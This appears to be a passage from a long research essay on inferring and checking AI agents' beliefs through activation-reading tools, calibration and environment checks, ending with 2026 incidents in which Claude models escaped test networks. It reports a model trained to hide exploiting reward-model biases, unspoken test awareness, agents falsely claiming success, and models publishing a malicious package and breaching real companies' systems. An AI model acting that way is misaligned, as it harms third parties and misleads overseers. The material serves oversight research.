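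where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The head start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Even the best of them left about a fifth of the variation unexplained, and an agent's belief about its surroundings could be in the missing part.

The method has revealed a belief that nobody was looking for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It seemed to have inferred from very little evidence that the user's first language was Russian. This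 led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later they found such examples.

### Why a close reconstruction can come from a false description

Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor can recover the activation from its text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "a clerk in Lisbon" whenever the storage agent was reading about old backups. The reconstructor could learn to produce the right activation from that phrase, and the NLA would score well even though the description was false.

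*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from Chalnev's version of the method were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet linear probes classified the same activations better. Chalnev took the high retrieval rate mostly as a sign that the training cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor's own activation is that of a model reading about a state, so a final learned step has to convert it into the activation of a model in that state.

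Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some early runs, which had no head start, degenerate into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To check whether the wording of their finished NLAs' descriptions contained a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly relying on the meaning. But these tests don't rule out false statements, such as the one about the clerk in Lisbon, because a false statement can keep the same meaning in every version.

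False statements are common. The researchers ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about the text against the original. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

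Two checks help sort true claims from false ones. The first is whether a claim recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims are more likely to be true. The second is how much worse the reconstruction gets when the claim is deleted. Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but the results were noisy. False claims related to the text can also help the reconstruction, since deleting them did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims.

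These figures cover only claims about text that the researchers could read. If a description of the storage agent includes "doubts that the backup exists", there is no text to check that claim against, and the error rate for such claims is unknown.

An investigator can test such a claim by changing the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at a single word-piece. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than it did after a random change of the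 same kind. This is good evidence that the model was using what the NLA described, and it meets the standard of use that Herrmann and Levinstein set for beliefs. A similar edit, meant to switch the planned rhyme in a couplet from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time, so a failed edit is weak evidence against a description.

### Activation oracles

An NLA's output may never include the fact an investigator cares about, but the investigator can ask an activation oracle about it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations and a question about them as input, and to answer in ordinary language.

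Researchers need activations with known answers to train the oracle. In one dataset, an opening instruction gives a model some property, such as a habit of bringing up quantum mechanics. Researchers record the model's activations during the conversation that follows and ask the oracle how the model engages the user. They know the instruction, so they can give the oracle the correct answer to learn from. Training usually also includes yes-or-no classification tasks and an exercise in which the oracle predicts the words before or after a series of activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles with narrow training already performed well on unfamiliar tests, and that each additional kind of training data improved their performance.

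For the storage agent, an investigator could ask an oracle, "Does the agent think this server is real?", but the question suggests an answer. An oracle that gets nothing useful from the activations can still produce a plausible reply, whereas an NLA that mentions a fake server does so without such a prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by about 10 per cent. Asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but invented story about memorable brand names. Their basic training recipe probably made both problems worse. StateWitness reduces the room for invention by making the reader choose between two fixed answers and measuring the margin between them.

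*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises a more basic problem, text inversion. Because activations contain a good deal of information about the surrounding text, an oracle could reconstruct that text and answer from it, as any reader of the transcript could. If the storage agent's instructions describe the server as a test copy, the oracle's answer "the agent thinks it is on a test copy" might only paraphrase those instructions. Some oracles trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something close to this. After training on two or three million examples of reproducing earlier words from activations, they ignored the question in one test and tried to recite the text.

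*Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends training on better conversations and on text the model wrote itself, and giving the oracle activations from several layers and positions. These changes improve the oracle, but they don't show where a given answer came from. A more direct control is to keep the candidate answers fixed and swap in a different activation, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does for its own method of ranking phrases. If the ranking stays the same, the activation wasn't responsible for it.

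### Models with known secrets

Text inversion is less of a worry when the answer isn't in the text. Researchers therefore often test these tools on models they have trained to play Taboo, where the model hints at a secret word but never says it. In one example from Karvonen and colleagues, the word was "tree", and the oracle revealed both the word and the model's aim of getting the user to guess it.

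*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on twelve Taboo models, made by training four base models to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying the word. Although the verbalisers were trained only on the original base models, their output included the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. This rate is useful to an investigator who checks a whole conversation, but someone who sampled a single position would usually miss the word. Some of the successes may also be guesses from the hints in the text.

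One way to reduce the influence of the text is to subtract the original model's activations from those of the altered model, which should remove much of what the two have in common. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern Denmark did this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. The differences revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models, and further training on differences improved the results on models that the verbaliser had not been trained on. The study is a useful outside check on Anthropic's method, but the technique requires an unaltered model for comparison. It therefore would not apply to the storage agent, whose mistake came from a note rather than from training.

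*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) tests for facts that a model may register but is unlikely to mention. It gives Qwen3-8B English essays by native speakers of nine different languages. The writer's native language helps the model predict the next word, but developers have probably not trained the model to state it. The essays don't name the language either, but their style may reveal it to a careful reader, so a fair comparison would include a language model that sees only the essay.

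Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate why a model behaved oddly. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to cater to 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

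Agents that could only talk to the model and read its NLA sometimes found the cause. Typically, a successful agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found NLA descriptions that referred to known biases in reward models. Agents that could search the corpus containing the invented documents often found them almost at once, and the NLA gave them no advantage. It did help agents that had to search all the training data, because without it they tended to look in the wrong part. The researchers concede that a language model with the full text would probably do well on most of their simpler tests. NLAs are therefore most valuable when the cause is not in any text the investigator has.

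The results depended on which layer the researchers read. An NLA reading a layer just before the middle of the model described the general idea of reward-model bias, while one reading a layer two-thirds of the way through named individual biases but not the general idea. References to the bias also rose sharply about halfway through the NLA's training and then fell, and the researchers don't understand why. Reading several layers and comparing NLAs from different stages of training would show whether a finding depends on these choices, but it would take considerably more resources.

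### Unspoken suspicion of a test

In the trial most relevant to an agent that mistakes a real server for a simulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. For each transcript, they chose 50 word-pieces at random from the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each. They marked the transcript as test-aware if an automatic grader judged that at least one description referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions.

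The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test, so reading the text alone would have found nothing.

Because one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, even a low error rate matters. If each description had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 5 per cent of transcripts would be flagged wrongly. The rule can also miss suspicions that appear only briefly. If 1 per cent of positions revealed the suspicion, a sample of 50 would catch it only 39 per cent of the time. This happened in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, where the NLA found fewer signs of suspicion than the model had openly written. Even descriptions of word-pieces right beside the written suspicion did not mention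 it.

Nobody can observe the model's true credence, so the researchers tested the measure by changing circumstances that should affect that credence. Making the prompts look more like real requests lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, although several differences were small enough to be chance. Adding an activation pattern for "this is a test" raised the measured awareness in all six evaluations where they tried this, and subtracting the pattern lowered it. The measure therefore moves in the right direction, but a figure of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model has a credence of 0.2.

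The same suspicion would be a false belief during real work, but the two flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The model was probably thinking about tests because its user was, and a mention of testing was mistaken for a belief about its own situation.

### Thought logging

Chalmers's proposed "thought logging" would record this difference. The log would list an AI system's most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change, with a credence where there is one. His sample log for a chess program lists its goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the resulting goal of making that move, and the move itself.

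Anthropic reports that in some of its 2026 cybersecurity tests, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, while a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A log for an agent in that position might read:

- **Goal:** Get into the server.
- **Judgement (credence 0.02):** The network is real.
- **Judgement (credence 0.9):** This password will work.
- **Action:** Log in.

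Anyone who knew about the misconfiguration could find the false belief in the second line. To write that line, a tool would have to supply the concepts "network" and "real", combine them into a statement, and identify the agent's attitude toward that statement.

Concepts are the easiest part of a sentence to recover from an activation. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary learned in training. Chalmers describes an autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million entries, of which about 100 are active at a time. One entry responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and boosting it made the model talk about the bridge repeatedly. But a list of active concepts doesn't show how they fit together. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

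The T-lens is one of a family of tools called lenses. The blogger mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, loosely defines a lens as anything that turns activations into output that people can partly read and that may bear on the model's behaviour. The output is usually a set of probabilities for different word-pieces, and sometimes a longer sequence. The oldest lens, the logit lens, reuses the model's last step, which multiplies the final activation by a matrix to score every word-piece in the vocabulary. Applying that matrix to an activation from an earlier layer ranks the word-pieces at that point. For an agent inspecting a server, the top words might be "network", "real" and "simulation". An investigator could tell from these what the agent was concerned with, but not what it had concluded.

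Some probes can combine concepts into statements. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues in which one probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third matches names to countries, giving statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". This works only for the kinds of statement the researchers planned for. NLAs and activation oracles can produce any sentence, including "the network is real".

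The attitude is the hardest part. An NLA description that contains "the network is real" is compatible with every row of this table.

| Attitude | What the agent might be thinking | If the network is real, is the agent mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The network is real, so this will reach someone's server | No |
| Disbelief | The designers want me to think that the network is real | Yes |
| Doubt | The network may be real | Not yet |
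| Supposition | If the network is real, this scan will set off an alarm | Can't tell |
| Mention | The instructions tell me to act as though the network is real | Can't tell |

A description may include a word such as "suspects" or "assumes", but NLAs often get such specific details wrong. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The word "deception" alone would have suggested a plan to deceive, but the descriptions referred to deception only at the word-piece where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone.

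Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of evidence about what an internal state represents: what the state correlates with and what it causes. Descriptions of activations mostly provide evidence of correlations, but attitudes such as belief show in a state's effects. An investigator could change an activation described as "the network is real" to one described as "the network is simulated". If an agent that had held back now attacks, it was probably acting on the belief that the network was real. If its behavior doesn't change, the agent may only have been mentioning the idea, or the edit may have failed.

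A full log would be endless, because anyone who believes one thing also believes countless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most significant ones. But an agent that has assumed since its first instruction that it is in a simulation may have no activation about whether the network is real when it logs in, so an NLA would have nothing to describe.

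## Checking the agent's beliefs against the world

An investigator who finds the belief "this network is simulated" in an agent's activations still has to examine the network to find out whether the belief is false. The investigator has to measure the state of the environment independently of the agent.

### Prediction errors in control engineering

Engineers who build navigation systems for aircraft rarely know the aircraft's true position during a flight. They can still test the system's estimate of it, because a good estimate should predict what the sensors will report next. An estimator such as a Kalman filter predicts each reading and also calculates how far the reading is likely to fall from the prediction. Engineers call the difference between the two the innovation. They square it and divide by its expected variance to get the normalised innovation squared:

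NIS = (z − ẑ)² / S,

where z is the reading, ẑ is the prediction and S is the variance.

Suppose the estimator predicts a height of 10.0 m, the sensor reads 11.2 m, and S is 0.16 m². Then NIS = 1.2²/0.16 = 9.0. If the estimator's assumptions are right, NIS should exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so a value of 9.0 sets off an alarm.

A slowly growing fault may never produce one large gap. USAFA ECE's *Fault Detection*, a teaching page on satellite navigation, therefore adds up the NIS values over a series of readings. In the example above, ten gaps of 0.6 m would each give a NIS of 2.25 and pass the single-reading test. The ten NIS values add up to 22.5, above the 95 per cent threshold of 18.3 for ten readings.

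Engineers can't tell from the alarm alone whether the height sensor is faulty or the aircraft is climbing faster than the estimator's model assumes. *Sensor/actuator fault diagnosis based on statistical analysis of innovation sequence* notes that with an ordinary Kalman filter, the alarm statistic changes in both cases. Drone software often has to act anyway. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* describes an autopilot that rejects a sensor's data when the gap exceeds a set limit. This works well if the sensor is at fault, but an estimator that is badly wrong could reject the readings that would correct it.

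Discarding surprising readings also makes the estimator look better than it is. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the usual standards no longer apply to the remaining readings, because the largest gaps between predicted and actual readings have been removed. If an agent accepted some evidence and dismissed the rest as a quirk of the simulation, an investigator who scored it only on the evidence it accepted would make the same mistake.

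To locate a fault, engineers can run several estimators, each leaving out a different source. If the alarms stop only in the estimator that ignores a certain satellite, that satellite is probably the cause. PX4, another drone autopilot, can run several estimators on different combinations of sensors and select the most consistent. An investigator could similarly run one copy of the storage agent without the note and another without the backup catalogue, to see which source leads to failed predictions.

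All these tests compare predictions with readings. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) explains that testing the estimated position itself requires the true position, which engineers have only in simulation or when an outside system tracks the vehicle.

### Scoring an agent's predictions

Before each command, a language-model agent can write down the result it expects and how confident it is. A program can then compare the prediction with the output. In Leveson's terms, a failed prediction is feedback that the agent's process model may contain an error.

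Suppose an agent makes 200 predictions at 98 per cent confidence and 20 of them fail. If its confidence were justified, about 4 would fail, with a variance of 200 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.92. The normalised squared gap is (20 − 4)²/3.92, or about 65, which is above the threshold of 3.84. The agent is right 90 per cent of the time when it claims 98 per cent confidence. That difference would matter to the storage agent, which should leave the files alone at a credence of 0.90.

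This calculation assumes that the predictions fail independently. If 18 of the 20 failures involve the same disk, the agent may have one false belief about that disk and be reliable about everything else. Sorting the failures by subject would show this. Predictions can also succeed when the belief behind an action is false. The storage agent would correctly predict that its command would remove 80 files, and only a prediction about the other disk would expose its mistake.

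Vague predictions can't be used to check an agent's beliefs. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested agents on AI research and recorded one saying "Pipeline is in strong state" when its system was averaging a score of about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. A prediction that the score would pass 1,000 within an hour would have clearly failed.

Agents sometimes make specific predictions without being asked. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) identified the turns in which a model's reasoning predicted how a computer would respond, then compared each prediction with the actual response. The model was right 69.9 per cent of the time, and 78.3 per cent after it was trained to predict such responses.

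In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents review fixes that the same underlying model had written for 100 software problems, and estimate the probability that each fix was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Fixes that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

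Newer models have replaced all three. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs first reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. But GPT lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad fixes, and a simple statistical correction to its original estimates cut the error to 0.01. An operator with a record of past predictions may therefore not need the more expensive review.

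Developers can also train agents to state their confidence more accurately. The usual method penalises the squared difference between the stated probability of success and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. For the agent with 20 failures in 200, the average penalty is 0.096 if it says 98 per cent and 0.090 if it says 90, so it does best by giving the true rate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent on simulated household tasks using scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities. The training cut the agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate.

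### Acting on a failed prediction

A failed prediction can prevent damage if it stops the agent in time. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents play unfamiliar video games and write their understanding of each game as a program. Before every action, the software used this program to predict the next screen, and it cancelled the rest of the plan at the first mismatch. On ten hard games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9 per cent with this check and 52.4 per cent without it, on a scale that rewards finishing levels in few moves.

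In one game, the agent believed it could reuse refuelling stations, but each worked only once. Without the check, it took 42 more actions after its first failed prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58 per cent of the unchecked agent's actions came after a failed prediction in the same plan. On another set of games, the complete system cost about $3.40 per completed level, compared with $4.00 for a basic one, though this doesn't isolate the cost of the check.

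The agent still has to work out which belief was wrong. In *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the agent turns each surprise into testable hypotheses. If the storage agent finds an empty disk where a note listed copies, it might consider that such notes go out of date after maintenance, or that it looked at the wrong disk. The system runs an experiment only if the result could change a decision, and it fixes in advance what would count for or against the hypothesis. The surprise that suggested a hypothesis can't by itself establish it. These rules make it harder for an agent to interpret every result as a reason to carry on.

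On simulated household tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 76.1 per cent of the time with this system and 44.8 per cent with a version that couldn't use what it had learned. The experiments use up some of the actions available for the task.

Software can also check an agent's assumptions before a command runs. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) studied 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent and found that 43.9 per cent contained at least one command that relied on a false assumption, such as that a file existed. Their tool identifies what a command requires and checks whether it is there, without changing anything. It caught 72 per cent of the faulty commands in a test set, and 94 per cent of its warnings were correct. A check typically took 1.5 milliseconds, compared with more than 14 seconds for a language model acting as a judge. In live use on 79 tasks, the tool reduced running time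 by 15.8 per cent and the amount of text processed by 11.8 per cent.

StateMirror would not have stopped the storage agent, because the delete command required only that the 80 files exist, and they did. The command would run whether or not the files had copies, so it did not show that the agent was relying on copies. Engineers would have to add a condition that copies exist.

### Looking at the environment directly

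Operators often learn what an agent has done from its own summary. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared such summaries with the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service cases. When agents failed at airline or shop tasks, they claimed success 45 to 47 per cent of the time. An agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database showed none. Language models that read the transcripts were poor at spotting these cases, even when given the full task specification, because they treated confident closing messages as evidence of success. In telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, agents falsely claimed success in only 3 per cent of failures. The tasks differed in other ways, so the checking may not explain the whole gap.

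An agent that falsely reports success doesn't necessarily believe it succeeded. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) points out that the agent may have misjudged the situation or may use "done" just to end a task. Sometimes the agent already has evidence that its claim is false. In *RUIBench* (2026), a set of robot tasks, Claude Code declared success in 82.1 per cent of the attempts it failed, usually without looking again. A separate model that saw only the final images Claude Code had already received recognised 70.2 per cent of the false claims examined.

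An agent may also think an action failed when it worked, for example because the confirmation got lost. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message while the software injected faults. When the agent simply retried after an error, it duplicated actions in 72 per cent of runs at the highest fault level. When a program first queried the system to see whether the action had worked, the share of runs with duplicates fell to 20 per cent, and task success rose from 64 to 100 per cent. Each figure comes from only 25 simulated runs.

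The query has to cover everything that matters. Mansoor and colleagues checked the contents of records because a record can exist with half its fields missing. Similarly, an investigator should compare the contents of the two files, because a matching filename on the other disk doesn't prove that the file is a usable copy.

A single successful check can also mislead. *Incident-Arena* (2026) included a database fault that an outside process reintroduced about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent ran a test that happened to succeed before the fault returned, then reported the fault fixed. Checks of the final outcome caught all 11 false reports.

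A tester should check whether a test network is sealed by trying to send a message out of it, rather than relying on its configuration file or the agent's instructions. The tester can run a program from the agent's position on the network, have it contact an outside machine they control, and look at that machine's log. If the message arrives, the network is open, as it was in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. If nothing arrives, another route may still be open, so the tester should try every kind of connection available to the agent.

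### Planting known facts

Testers can set up the situation themselves so that they already know the truth. They might prepare ten folders, wipe the backups of five and leave evidence of this in the maintenance log. They would then ask the agent which folders have backups and watch which ones it deletes. If the agent treats a wiped backup as intact, they know it is wrong.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios in which later information made something an agent had stored out of date. They tested each scenario in three ways, which would look like this for the storage agent:

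- Ask whether the old fact still holds: "Does the other disk still have copies?"
- Ask a question that assumes the old fact: "Which folder on the other disk holds the copies?"
- Give the agent a task that depends on the change, such as freeing up space, without mentioning the disk.

Models often accepted outdated assumptions in a question. They also had trouble recognising when one change should affect other memories. An agent might learn that a technician wiped the disk without concluding that the note about duplicates is now wrong.

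Questioning an agent at several points can show where it fails to update its beliefs. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 cases in which an agent had ignored a new observation. The researchers questioned the agent before it acted, after it acted but before it saw the result, and after it saw the result. It formed a strong, incorrect belief as soon as it acted and kept that belief when the result contradicted it. This resembles the case of the Gemini agent that assumed it had created a folder even though the command had failed. The researchers chose only cases in which the agent had ignored an observation, so their results don't show how common the problem is.

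Planted facts measure performance only on the kinds of change the tester thought of. An agent that recognises a planted fact may also take more care with it than with real data.

### Beliefs that are hard to check

An investigator can check an agent's belief about a future event only by recording the prediction, waiting and scoring it, which doesn't help if the agent does something irreversible in the meantime. Beliefs about people's intentions are even harder to check, because people may answer falsely when asked.

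*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models as simulators of the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players move at the same time. When the model wasn't given the other players' moves, plans looked more successful in its simulation than they were in the real game. Using the model to choose between moves helped mainly when it was given the other players' moves. An agent's own simulation is therefore weak evidence for a plan that depends on what other people will do.

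A checker can miss even a false belief about the present if it relies on the same faulty source as the agent. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) has two parts of an agent describe the same situation and sends any contradictions back for revision. This check needs no outside measurement, but if both parts trusted the storage agent's note, they would agree that copies exist.

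Using different models doesn't guarantee independent judgments. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before each attempt began, whether it would succeed. All three agreed in 87 per cent of cases, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right, because the models were too optimistic about the same tasks. When the models looked for problems first, they agreed in only 44 per cent of cases, but 38 per cent of the shared predictions were right.

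A useful check needs evidence that doesn't come from the source the agent relied on. A second model that reads the same outdated backup catalogue will repeat the agent's mistake, while a simple script that opens the files on the backup disk can find it. In the vault example from research on eliciting latent knowledge, the video has been tampered with, so someone would have to open the vault to discover the theft, however carefully they watched the video.

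### Choosing what to check

An agent acts on far more beliefs than anyone can afford to verify. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, compare the value of checking a belief with its cost. If q is the probability that the belief is false, the value of a check is

V = min{q × loss, (1 − q) × gain}.

The loss is the harm from acting on the belief if it is false, and the gain is the benefit from acting on it if it is true. The storage agent's credence of 0.97 gives q = 0.03, with a loss of 20 and a gain of 1. The value of checking is the smaller of the expected loss, 0.60, and the expected gain, 0.97. Comparing the options also gives 0.60, because deleting without a check is worth 0.37, while checking first and deleting only if copies exist is worth 0.97 before subtracting the time and effort of the check. The agent should list the other disk and compare the files if the time and effort of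 doing so amount to less than 0.60.

Under the formula, a check is worth little when the belief is almost certainly true or almost certainly false, because the result is unlikely to change the decision. This is reasonable only if q is accurate. An overconfident agent will skip the checks it most needs. If the storage agent's notes are wrong 10 per cent of the time and it is about to delete the files anyway, a check by someone else is worth 0.10 × 20 = 2. The estimate of q should therefore come from a record of how often similar beliefs have been wrong, if one exists.

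Wu and colleagues tested their system on a small agent with 26 written facts about a changing simulated world. Without checks, the agent succeeded on 85.8 per cent of steps that used a fact that was still true and 6.3 per cent of steps that used one that had become false. Choosing checks by their value raised overall success to 71.9 per cent, while a policy that rechecked facts without considering the value of each check reached 61.9 per cent under the same limit on checks. Without a limit, the selective system spent 11.0 per cent of its steps on checks and the other policy spent 70.7 per cent. Replacing the system's estimates of q with poorly calibrated ones lowered success by 13 percentage points, more than any other change they tried.

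A belief also becomes more doubtful with age. For a fact confirmed t days ago, Wu and colleagues' model reduces to

q(t) = q∞(1 − e^(−κt)),

where q∞ is the long-run probability that the recorded fact is false, and κ measures how quickly such facts change. With q∞ = 0.2 and κ = 0.02 per day, the chance that the storage agent's copies have gone is 1.9 per cent after 5 days and 4.9 per cent after 14. By then, deleting the files without a check is no longer worthwhile, since the break-even point is about 4.8 per cent. An undated note gives the agent no way to make this calculation, which is itself a reason to check.

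If an agent will act unless someone stops it, an operator can rank possible checks by (q × loss) / cost. The table ranks checks for the storage agent this way, using invented numbers.

| Belief | Chance it is false | Loss if false | Cost of check | Expected loss divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other disk holds copies of the 80 files | 0.10 | 20 | 0.05 | 40 |
| The permitted folder contains no links to other folders | 0.002 | 50 | 0.01 | 10 |
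| The server's clock is right, so the log will show the correct times | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The operator should check the copies first, even though a mistake about the links would do more harm, and then check the links if the budget allows. The operator should skip the clock, because checking it costs more than the loss it would prevent.

The ranking includes only beliefs that someone has thought to list, so it would probably have missed the catalyst at Moerdijk.

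## The 2026 Claude incidents: false belief or disregard?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents, found among 141,006 runs, in which a Claude model had entered the systems of a real organisation.

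All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a secret called the flag. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises. No prompt specified which systems were in scope. Claude could therefore leave the practice network and attack a stranger's server without breaking any rule about where it could go, so a compliance test would have had no such rule to check.

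### The first explanation

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed the package in under an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost contact with its practice target, looked for alternatives online and broke into another company's application.

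Anthropic concluded that Claude had acted on a false belief that everything it could reach belonged to the exercise. The company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said Claude's belief was arguably reasonable given its instructions. It was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it realised its target was real.

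Some details in the July report already fitted this explanation badly. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that issued the (genuine) security certificates, and partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on.

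### Why Anthropic changed its mind

On 9 September, Anthropic said in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it was no longer confident in its first explanation. It said it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents and should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". After further tests, it attributed the models' conduct to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

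An agent may sincerely hold a false belief that it reached through biased reasoning. It shows disregard if it would have done the same thing without that belief, or if it thought the harm fairly likely and went ahead anyway.

A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe, apart from a fourth incident that Anthropic had identified in August. That incident occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Because Anthropic was judging its own models, it also signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR received access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

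### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it said when asked

Mythos 5's run lasted 1,881 actions. It reached the internet at about action 30, had decided to publish the package by action 70 and published it at about action 1,400. Anthropic gave separate copies of the model the same evidence one output at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and compared their interpretations with those made during the run. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly judged 1 per cent that way, treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27 per cent.

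Bias may not explain the whole gap. The separate copies were answering a direct question, while the working model often had no occasion to raise it. The copies also hadn't read the prompt, where the working model was told there was no internet access. Anthropic had pointed out in July that exercises of this kind often include realistic details, so such details aren't clear evidence that a target is real.

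But even a strong expectation should give way as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose the prompt leaves an agent with a credence of 0.01 that the network is real, and each new sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would raise its credence to 0.56, and ten would raise it to 0.91. The signs in the Mythos 5 run weren't fully independent, since a thorough replica of the internet could produce many of them at once. Even so, the model saw a great many, and it counted some of them as evidence of a simulation. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

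Anthropic also paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the plan, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250. At about action 870, the software replaced the earlier transcript with a summary, and the share fell almost to zero. It was still there when the package went online, but jumped to about 40 per cent after a second summary.

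The timing of the question therefore affects the verdict. An investigator who asked only when Mythos 5 published the package would have found that it seemed sure it was in a simulation, but at the time of the decision it would usually have admitted that it might do real harm.

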